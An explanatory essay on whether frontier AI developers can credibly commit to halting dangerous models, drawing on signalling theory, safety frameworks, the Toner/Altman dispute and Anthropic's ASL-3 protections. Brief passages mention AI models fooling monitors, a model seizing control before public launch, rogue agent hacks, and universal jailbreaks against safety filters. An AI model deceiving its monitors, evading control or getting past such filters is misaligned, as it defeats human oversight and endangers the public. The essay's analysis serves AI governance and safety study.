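# Can AI developers show in advance that they would halt or restrict a dangerous model?

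## What a halt is and why outsiders doubt the promise of one

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All four have published policies under which they would withhold a model or stop developing it if it were dangerous enough. In such a halt, the company stops or postpones the training, internal use or release of a model. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds.

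Developers make this promise before the dangerous model exists, when making it costs them almost nothing. They would have to keep it later, when the company has paid for the training, has a model better than anything on the market and knows that rivals are close behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls even a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Readers today have to guess how the company will behave under that pressure, and a company with no intention of stopping could publish the same promise.

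Even Holden Karnofsky, a supporter of such promises who helped develop the idea behind them, wrote in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

### The forms a halt can take

A halt can come at any stage of a model's life, and outsiders generally see more of it the later it comes.

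At the earliest stage, a developer can postpone or interrupt a training run. No customer has the model yet, so outsiders would notice no change. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September 2026, as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026). Anthropic had paused some of its own training for several weeks that summer, and the public learned of it only when the company chose to disclose it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. During those weeks, an outsider could not have distinguished the halt from ordinary work. Announced pauses are also hard to assess, because only the company knows how much computing stood idle and how much moved to another project.

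The next stage is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. It matters because staff sometimes work with versions that refuse no request, and an internal model may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs, as Kwon and Casper (2026) describe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. A developer that delays this step goes without its own best tool during the delay. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build the next ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

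Outsiders cannot count those 14 days without help. Internal use leaves none of the traces that a public release does in user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. Kwon and Casper conclude that outsiders learn about internal use only when companies choose to disclose it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries are confidential and the law provides no independent way to verify them.

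A delayed release is easier to see because anyone can observe that a product is missing from the market. But outsiders still depend on the developer to tell them whether the model exists and whether it is being held back for safety or because it is unfinished. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company delayed a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". A developer can also delay one release while continuing its other work. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had no plan to release "Model 2", an internal system that appeared more powerful than its top models, but was not slowing development broadly.

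That combination worries some people more than a launch would. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand it and react, and that a model capable of seizing control would probably do its damage before any public launch. If so, withholding a model from the public, the most noticeable kind of halt, does little to reduce the risk of a developer losing control of its own system. It still does a good deal to prevent misuse by customers, since they have no access to the model.

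Instead of withholding a model entirely or selling it freely, a developer can restrict its release by offering it only to chosen users or blocking some of its capabilities. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page technical account of Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected technology partners access, but did not intend to release the model to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. Outsiders can observe much of a restricted release, since people know whether they have access and users can test the blocks.

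A developer can also restrict or withdraw a model after launch. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes options that include blocking individual users, limiting how often or for what purposes people use the model, removing it from the market, and destroying it. Customers notice a full withdrawal immediately. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to pull models once other businesses have built on them.

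A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, and no one can recall those copies, so the last chance to halt it comes before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for postponing such a model in 2025. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* quoted him as saying that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back".

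### What is supposed to trigger a halt

Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at guiding the production of biological weapons. They compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards become necessary. A frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Many of these policies set stricter safeguards for each successive threshold. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

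The core of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a threshold, the developer will either have named safeguards in place or halt. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's example, the threshold is reached when a model could coach a malicious person to a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one. That person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

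The "then" requires the developer to offer the model only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from extracting such advice, which in practice means training it to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring requests. The developer must also guard the weights well enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it, and would probably have to pause development once warning signs appeared.

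Deciding whether a model has met the "if" condition takes judgement. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build the weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run it. Testers instead use harmless laboratory stand-ins or, more often, questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution.

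Under an if-then commitment, a developer has to halt only if its safeguards are late. A developer that gets its filters and security ready in time fully keeps its commitment without ever halting, so a long record of kept commitments can leave its willingness to halt untested.

Frameworks also differ in the form of halt they include. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, OpenAI would halt development of a model at its "critical" level until the safeguards met the standard for that level. Meta would withhold a "high" risk model from release and stop developing a "critical" one. NVIDIA's highest risk score calls for a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, a process that need not end in a halt. Amazon promises not to deploy a model past its thresholds without safeguards, but does not commit to pausing development and leaves unclear whether "deployment"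 includes use inside the company, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Developers keep revising these documents, and there are still few outside checks on whether developers follow them.

### Who needs to know, and what

A government has to decide whether it can leave the matter to the developer or must inspect and legislate. To decide, it needs test results and information about the safeguards, including those on models used internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions a developer could answer, such as how long internal models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors. They propose that developers publish summaries and give the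 sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties, because full public answers could help competitors and attackers.

Developers want to know whether their rivals would stop too. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. It says its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company in that position has some reason to doubt its rivals' promises, even if it means to keep its own.

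Customers want a product that is safe and stays available, so they ask whether a model they have built on could be withdrawn and what would replace it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write the right to restrict a model into their contracts and define fallbacks for users in advance. Without a fallback, customers' applications could break in a shutdown, and those customers could switch to a competitor.

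Investors need to know how much revenue a halt would put at risk, and this became pressing for Anthropic when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei announced eleven days later that the company had delayed training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models, and he wrote of "costly delays". The shares rose 15.9 percent that day. The reason can't be determined from one day's trading, but the rise counts against the assumption that investors punish every delay.

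Employees see far more than outsiders do. They need to know whether a safety team's objection can actually stop a launch, and many of them can leave if it can't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies took an interest in the practice once candidates told them so. If he is right, a reputation for restraint helps a developer recruit, which gives it a motive to keep its promise and also to look as if it would.

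Members of the public bear the risk whether or not they use the product. Few will read a 244-page technical document, so they most need to know whether somebody independent has checked it. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough".

A developer usually addresses all these people in the same document. A firm promise to stop reassures a regulator but may alarm a shareholder, so the developer has an incentive to use wording that each can interpret in their own way.

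### Being able to halt and being willing to

Much of what developers can show in advance concerns their ability to halt a model. O'Brien and colleagues write that a quick withdrawal takes triggers agreed in advance, a written response plan, people with the authority to decide, and tools for cutting off access. They separately discuss why a company might not act. A company that withdraws a model could lose money and reputation, face legal trouble, and fall behind a less careful competitor. It could make all the preparations and still give in to those pressures.

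A stopping drill is a rehearsal of pausing training, withdrawing a model or cutting off access. A successful drill shows that the procedure works and that staff know who may order it. But it takes place when little is at stake, so it cannot show that the same people would stop a model if a year's revenue depended on it. A developer may also sincerely want to withdraw a model and find that it cannot, because the weights are public or because a hospital would lose a service it relies on.

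The ability to halt and the willingness to do so are not fully separate, because preparation makes a halt easier and people are more willing to do easy things. A developer that says it would stop but has made no arrangements to do so is therefore hard to believe. Preparation is only a first step toward making the promise credible, and its absence is probably stronger evidence against the promise than its presence is for it.

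A weakness of statements of willingness is that the speaker often decides whether the condition for halting has been met. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but no outsider could demonstrate that Anthropic had come to believe differently. A threshold is better in this respect because another person could check a test result, though at present the developer usually runs the test and interprets the score. Actual halts are better evidence still, but they don't show how much longer a developer would be willing to wait. Anthropic's latest training delay, which Amodei says followed no incident, shows that the company was willing to give up at least six weeks, but not whether it would give up a year.

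Some argue that thresholds, staged safeguards, drills and past halts show that a developer is willing to halt, because one that meant to press on regardless would not bother with them. Sceptics answer that developers break promises to halt when keeping them becomes expensive, whatever they prepared beforehand. Others think the promise is believable only when outside inspectors can check it or a law can enforce it.

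## How a visible act can reveal an intention

A developer's promise to halt is what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when false as when true. Listeners have little reason to believe cheap talk from someone who benefits from being believed. They can learn more from a costly signal, a visible act that a developer unwilling to halt would lose too much by imitating.

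Economists and scholars of war worked out most of this theory decades ago. They found that an act can make a promise more believable by showing what the person making it is already like, or by changing what that person will want to do when the time comes to keep it.

### Giving up the freedom to back out

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear deterrence, studied promises that people will later have good reason to break. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet, but the kidnapper can't believe him because, once free, the victim will have no reason to keep his word. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he talks. This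 gives the victim a reason to stay silent, so the kidnapper can let him go.

Schelling made the same point about companies. A corporation benefits when the law lets people sue it, even though this sounds like a burden, because few people would lend it money or sign a contract with it if they could not sue.

A developer that promises to halt is in much the same position as Schelling's kidnap victim. By Schelling's reasoning, it should give someone the power to penalize it for breaking the promise, such as a customer's right to compensation if it launches a model past a threshold. A published framework does not by itself give outsiders that power, because the developer can rewrite it.

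### Why the act must cost the unwilling more

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) asked how people can show a quality they already have. He imagined an employer who cannot tell more productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. A less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. Applicants can acquire education, which in this model adds nothing to their output but is harder for the less productive. Counting effort as well as money, an amount of education *y* costs a less productive applicant *y* and a more productive one *y*/2.

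Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studied would earn 2 and spend 1.5, leaving 0.5, so he does better by taking the wage of 1 without studying. A more productive applicant spends only 0.75 on the same education and keeps 1.25, so she does better by studying. Only the more productive applicants study, and the employer's experience confirms that educated workers are more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups perfectly, so raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the productive applicants more without improving the sorting.

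The result depends on education being harder for one group than for the other. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Expense alone therefore doesn't make a signal informative. A developer that spent heavily on a safety institute would show only that it had the money, if a developer with no intention of halting could have afforded the institute just as easily.

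Spence also found stable situations in which everyone signals and employers learn nothing from it. If employers treat a missing qualification as proof of low productivity, and the qualification is easy enough to get, both groups will get it. With equal numbers in each group, this can happen with any requirement below half a unit. Frontier safety frameworks may have reached this point. So many developers now publish one that a developer without one would look careless, and having one does little to set a company apart, though its contents still might.

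In another of his results, applicants can get education only in lumps of one unit or three, and no requirement separates the more productive from the less productive. One unit is worth getting even for the less productive applicants, and three units are not worth getting even for the more productive ones. A developer may face a similar gap between publishing a document, which any company can do, and giving up a year of sales, which even a sincere company would refuse to do just to prove its sincerity.

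Spence's job market differs from the AI industry in two ways. His employer eventually finds out how good each worker is and can correct a mistaken belief. Outsiders could be wrong for years about whether a developer would halt, if its safeguards are always ready in time and it never has to. But Spence also assumed that applicants look for work too rarely to try to build a reputation for honesty. Frontier developers are few and release models often, so if one broke a promise, outsiders might not believe its next one.

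### Paying now and paying later

Political scientists took up the idea to explain how states convince one another that they are willing to fight. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can do this. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to be penalised later if they break a promise, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. They send a sunk cost signal when they incur a cost now that they cannot recover, whatever they do later, as in Fearon's example of mobilising troops.

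A developer would tie its hands by signing a contract that let customers reclaim their fees if it released a model that exceeded a risk threshold. The contract would give the developer a reason to halt even if it had signed for the publicity. A developer would send a sunk cost signal by delaying a launch and losing several weeks of revenue. The lost revenue would give it no reason to halt next time and would matter only as evidence of what sort of company it is.

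In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by sending a costly signal and then backing down when challenged. Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. A developer that tied its hands would run a similar but milder risk. Current tests often cannot establish whether a model is dangerous, so a strict commitment would sometimes force the developer to halt a harmless one.

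### A worked example of a signal

In this invented example with invented numbers, one developer would halt a dangerous model and another would not. A developer gains 10 if outsiders believe it would halt, because regulators trouble it less and cautious customers buy from it. To convince them, it has to let in outside testers and hire people with the power to block a launch. These preparations cost the willing developer 6 and the unwilling one 14, because the unwilling one also has to deal with staff and testers who obstruct launches it wants to make.

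The willing developer gains a net 4 by preparing. The unwilling one would lose a net 4, so it doesn't prepare, and outsiders can rely on preparation as a sign of willingness.

If the gain rises from 10 to 20, perhaps because governments start buying only from developers they trust, the willing developer comes out 14 ahead and the unwilling one 6 ahead. Both now prepare, so outsiders can no longer use preparation to tell them apart, even though the preparation itself hasn't changed. In this example, preparation distinguishes the two developers only while the gain is between 6 and 14. Below 6, neither prepares. A reputation for restraint probably becomes more valuable as the AI business grows, so a sign that once distinguished careful developers can stop doing so.

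Outsiders would presumably notice that everybody was preparing and be less impressed. The gain from preparing would then shrink, and some unwilling developers would stop pretending. Most real signs are therefore likely to fall somewhere between perfect and worthless, and an outsider has to decide how much each one should change their mind.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a given developer would halt. Out of 100 such developers, the outsider would expect 30 to be willing. If 90 percent of the willing developers and half of the 70 unwilling ones prepare, that gives 27 willing and 35 unwilling developers, or 62 in total. The chance that a prepared developer is willing is then 27 in 62, or about 44 percent. If only 10 percent of the unwilling developers prepare, that gives 7 instead of 35, and the chance rises to 27 in 34, or about 79 percent.

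| Share of unwilling developers that prepare | Belief after seeing preparation | Belief after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 10% | 79% | 5% |

In the middle row, preparation raises the outsider's belief only modestly, while a lack of preparation lowers that belief a great deal, because nearly every willing developer would have prepared. People who disagree about what preparation proves often disagree about the share in the left-hand column. Nobody has measured that share for real developers, and measuring it would be hard because an unwilling company has no reason to admit that it is unwilling.

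### Changing the decision itself

The worked example depends on companies differing in character. Schelling's kidnapper doesn't need to know the victim's character, because the confession would keep the victim quiet whether he was honest or a liar. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this distinction between signalling and commitment, which international relations scholars had often muddled.

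Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all developers are identical and decide only by comparing expected losses. One of them has a model that may be dangerous. Going ahead carries an expected loss of 9, for example from a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would cost the company 90. Halting would cost it 12 in lost sales and idle staff. A developer halts only when the expected loss from going ahead exceeds the cost of halting, so this one goes ahead.

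Suppose halting would cost a company 12 and going ahead would cost it 9, so it would go ahead. Preparation or a penalty can change that decision without making anyone at the company more conscientious. If the company has kept an older model ready for its customers and has other work ready for its computers, halting might cost it only 7, so it would halt. If instead a contract or a law makes it pay 4 for launching past a threshold, going ahead would cost 13 and halting 12, so it would also halt.

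The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If the company sees only a 50 percent chance of enforcement, a penalty of 4 counts as 2, so going ahead costs 11, less than the 12 for halting, and the company launches. With these numbers, the chance of enforcement has to exceed 75 percent for the company to halt. Both arrangements also fail if the cost of halting rises far enough. If a close rival pushed the original cost from 12 to 20, preparation that saved 5 would still leave it at 15, above the expected loss of 9 from going ahead. The penalty would raise the cost of going ahead only to 13, still below 20.

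The expected loss of 9 also includes only the company's own losses from a disaster. Most of the harm might fall on other people, and a purely calculating developer would ignore that harm unless a court or customers made the company pay for it.

An outsider therefore has to judge the same act both as a signal and as a commitment. A stopping drill, for example, is a weak signal but may still be useful as a commitment if it makes a real halt easier. Many acts work in both ways. Mobilising troops costs a government money and also leaves the army better placed to fight.

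### Four kinds of cost, and a quarrel over two chatbots

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote in October 2023. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. Strictly, that describes only tying hands, but the paper goes on to list four mechanisms that differ in when the sender pays and whether it can get the money back:

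- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, such as a promise to test and evaluate AI models.
- Sunk costs are part of the price from the start. Examples are licensing requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as when a developer agrees to continuing verification of its systems or to a running account of how its data centres use their AI chips.
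- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time. The paper's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can follow.

Of the four kinds of cost, reducible costs look like the weakest evidence of intention. A developer that expects to recover its money from a better product would invest whether or not it cared about safety. Spence saw the same problem with education. If education is valuable enough in itself, everyone gets it and employers stop learning about applicants from it. Installment costs have an advantage over a single large payment, because outsiders can see whether the developer is still paying.

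The paper then compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document that described the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The paper described the delay as a deliberate decision not to "productize" the technology (quoted in Orland, 2023).

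CSET found Anthropic's delay a more convincing signal than OpenAI's system card. Anthropic gave up revenue it could have earned by releasing earlier, which CSET classed as an installment cost that the company could not offset later. The system card was useful to researchers but did less to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT about four months earlier had attracted far more attention and appeared to push competitors into cutting corners.

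By Spence's test, the case for Anthropic is weaker than it looks. The delay separates Anthropic from a less careful company only if that company would have lost more by waiting. A young company that was not ready to serve millions of users might also have waited and lost little, and outsiders could not easily have told the difference. The paper's argument about OpenAI was stronger because it compared a document with a product launch, which was a much larger act.

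Toner, an author of the paper, was also a member of OpenAI's board. A few weeks before the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he met her to complain about the paper, according to a New York Times report by Metz, Mickle and Isaac. He told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her. He considered the paper dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the data that OpenAI had used to build its technology. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand what AI developers intend.

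Senior leaders at OpenAI, including board member Ilya Sutskever, then discussed whether to remove Toner. Soon afterwards, Sutskever unexpectedly joined the directors who wanted to dismiss Altman. The statement he read to Altman said the board was dismissing Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

It is uncertain how much the paper had to do with this. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker account, based on one source, that Altman set directors against one another to force Toner out. The writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), thought that the paper was a pretext and that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors.

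The dispute over Altman's honesty continued after the dispute over the paper ended. In an interview that Fortune (2024) covered, Toner accused him of repeated dishonesty. In May 2026 a lawyer for Elon Musk, who had sued OpenAI, pressed Altman in court about similar accusations from board members. Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that Altman mostly asked the lawyer to point to specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations.

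The dismissal also tested a commitment that OpenAI had made years before. The company had tied its hands by putting its commercial arm under a nonprofit board and saying that the directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors. But when the board used its power to dismiss Altman, nearly all of the company's 800 or so employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days, as Metz and colleagues describe. The directors were not trying to halt a model, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what would happen if they tried. But a board that cannot keep a chief executive out after dismissing him would probably struggle to overrule him about a launch.

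### How outsiders misread the signs

Toner described her paper as scholarship, and Altman worried about how it would look during a federal investigation. Developers' own signals have the same problem, because several audiences see each one and interpret it differently.

For example, Anthropic at first released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The University of Maryland says the programme was meant to let defenders prepare for the model's offensive potential before less responsible actors had anything comparable. On that account, Anthropic gave up sales to protect other people. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, saw the restricted release as publicity. He points out that Anthropic later added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who would pay, and he compares this with 2019, when OpenAI described its GPT-2 model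 as too dangerous to release in full.

Marcus has found a real weakness in this kind of signal. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful the model is. A developer with no interest in safety might welcome the attention, which would make withholding the model a smaller sacrifice than outsiders suppose. But the later sale is poor evidence of insincerity. An if-then commitment allows a release once the safeguards are ready, so a sincere developer might have done the same. To judge whether the developer was sincere, an outsider would need to know how good the safeguards were.

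Audiences can also misjudge how costly an act was. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from firms in other industries and countries. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial, but an official used to drug trials that last years may see it as trivial. Some signals are also unintentional. People drew conclusions from ChatGPT's launch about how OpenAI ranked speed against caution, though OpenAI did not launch it to communicate that.

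Secrecy causes a different problem, because an act that nobody sees cannot persuade anybody. Developers have good reason to hide some of the most informative acts, such as security work. CSET describes a trade-off between openness and security that developers and governments have to manage, and suggests that they consider whether, how and to whom to reveal something.

Secrecy also lets a developer announce the pauses that reflect well on it without disclosing the staff requests for a pause that managers refused. An outsider who knows of three pauses, but not how many requests managers refused, should be cautious about treating the three as typical.

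CSET calls sending more than one signal "multivalent signalling" and notes that the signals can strengthen or contradict each other. OpenAI's system card and the ChatGPT launch sent conflicting signals. A developer also sends conflicting signals when it calls for the whole industry to slow down and releases a more powerful model within a few months. An outsider who counts only the reassuring acts will be too trusting, but counting only the launches overlooks real sacrifices. It makes more sense to weigh each act by how much a developer with no intention of halting or restricting a dangerous model would have sacrificed to do it. A speech would then usually count for less than a delay, and a short delay for less than a long one.

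CSET recommends that governments include costly signals in tabletop exercises, in which officials act out a crisis, and in talks with allies and competitors. The aim is to learn before a crisis how the other side interprets a given act. Officials could likewise ask developers in advance which delays they would consider expensive and which they would barely notice.

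## The view that visible preparation shows willingness to halt

Several people who helped shape frontier safety frameworks think a developer's preparations are evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model. They reason that a company determined to launch every model would have little reason to set thresholds that could embarrass it, or to build safeguards that nobody yet required. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made the claim most directly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says that adopting such a policy should ideally be "a strong and reliable signal" of how likely a developer is to notice when building more capable models has become too dangerous, and to respond properly.

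In METR's view, a good policy needs thresholds, safeguards, tests that catch warning signs early, and a way for others to check whether the developer is following it.

Other supporters emphasise different things. Karnofsky, who worked on if-then commitments with METR and later joined Anthropic, argues in the Carnegie Endowment primer that the commitments make companies plan ahead and give regulators a tested model to copy. Amodei expects one company's good practice to spread to its rivals. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, asks what outsiders would need to see before they could reasonably trust a developer.

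### Why preparation might count as evidence

A threshold published early gives people a standard to hold the company to. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment perhaps the most notable part of the policy it had published in September 2023. At that time no launch depended on where Anthropic set its thresholds, so it had less reason to choose convenient ones. If it later crossed one without the promised safeguards, an employee or a journalist could cite the policy against it.

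METR wanted even a justified exception to be uncomfortable for the developer. It suggested that a developer could reserve the right to continue past a limit if reckless rivals posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. But the developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

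Building safeguards costs much more than setting thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that several teams, including security, had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards. Anthropic could have used those people and that money for products instead.

Spending on safeguards is worth more to a company that would halt a dangerous model, because it can't launch on time without them. A company that would launch anyway gets mainly a better reputation. By that logic, the safeguards outsiders never see are the strongest evidence of willingness to halt, because they do nothing for a company's reputation. Security is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing an expensive model.

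A company that has prepared also has fewer excuses. Suppose a test for dangerous capabilities gives an ambiguous result. If the company has no safeguards ready, being cautious means delaying the launch for months, so its managers have a strong motive to decide that the model is probably fine. If it has already built safeguards such as filters, it only has to pay to run them. It also can't claim that the safeguards are impossible or that nobody knows what they would involve.

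Amodei also claims that good practice spreads between companies, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says this almost always works once a few have done it. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to organise it. He doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe version. He admits that although the leading company has the most influence over the others, being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

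Employees who joined a company because of its restraint also make its promise more believable, because many of them would object if it dropped that restraint.

Some evidence suggests that practices spread between companies. Reviewing its policy after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies had since built filters against bioweapons advice much like its own. But the British government was advocating such policies at the same time, and the story about recruits comes from Amodei himself, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from one company's example.

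Brundage argues that rivals would care about such evidence because companies cut corners partly for fear that others will overtake them by doing so, and it is easier to be careful when you know that others are. His *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* sets a demanding standard for that knowledge. Outsiders should be highly confident that a developer won't accidentally cause a catastrophe, help someone else cause one, or let thieves take the means to cause one. They should be equally confident that its statements about risks, safeguards and uses are complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning deliberate harm. If the developer's plans changed, outsiders should be able to see the change early enough to act.

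Brundage judged before the 2024 US election that no pre-launch testing had come near that standard. Published preparations help most with his requirement for early warning. A developer that loosens its thresholds or lets its safeguards lapse gives outsiders reason to worry, possibly well before it has a dangerous model.

### How Anthropic's safety levels work

Developers released models in stages before they had any thresholds. OpenAI published the smallest version of its GPT-2 language model in February 2019 and the full version that November, and watched for misuse in between. It had not published a test for when to release the next version, so outsiders had nothing to compare its decisions with.

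In its 2023 policy, Anthropic set out safeguards that increase in stages and specified in advance what would trigger each stage. It called the stages AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 is for systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe. The explainer *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* gives the example of a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 and ASL-3 have mattered most in practice.

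| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Early signs of dangerous capabilities | The model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction, or Anthropic can't show that it is well short of this |
| Protection against misuse | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Also filters that work in real time, monitoring, and rewards for people who report weaknesses |
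| Protection against theft of the weights | Defences against opportunistic thieves | Defences against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state |

The trigger for ASL-3 has two parts. Under the second, Anthropic must apply the stricter safeguards unless it has established that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, so the burden of proof is on the company. Before it releases a model under ASL-3, it must also establish that the model doesn't need ASL-4. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill in the details once it better understood what such models could do.

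### The switch to ASL-3

Anthropic first used its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to launch under ASL-2, but had improved somewhat on tests related to biological weapons. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next frontier model even if it had not shown they were necessary, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It wanted to be ready before the protections became compulsory, and it expected to need practice.

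Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on several of the weapons tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model behaved qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. These findings did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule it out. The company said it might remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4.

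The main protection against misuse was a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. These separate language models screen users' prompts and Claude's answers, and block a narrow range of harmful information as it appears. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited uses, weapons-related uses that could be legitimate, and clearly harmless uses, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the filters covered only biological weapons.

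The filters target universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a subject. Anthropic focused on these because its expert advisers thought an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, so a trick that worked once would be of little use. Slower programs look for attacks that the filters missed. Anthropic also paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, hired firms to watch for them on black markets, and exempted vetted customers from some of the blocks.

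Anthropic adopted more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. An employee who needs access has to use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a tight enough limit would make copying them slow, and a thief would probably set off an alarm before finishing. ASL-3 does not cover state-backed attackers who specifically target Anthropic, or sophisticated insiders.

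Some of this preparation was expensive. The filters need what Anthropic describes as a moderate amount of extra computing, and they sometimes block legitimate work. The company had expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security. It reported 5.2 percent, including "security-adjacent" roles, and counted the requirement as met.

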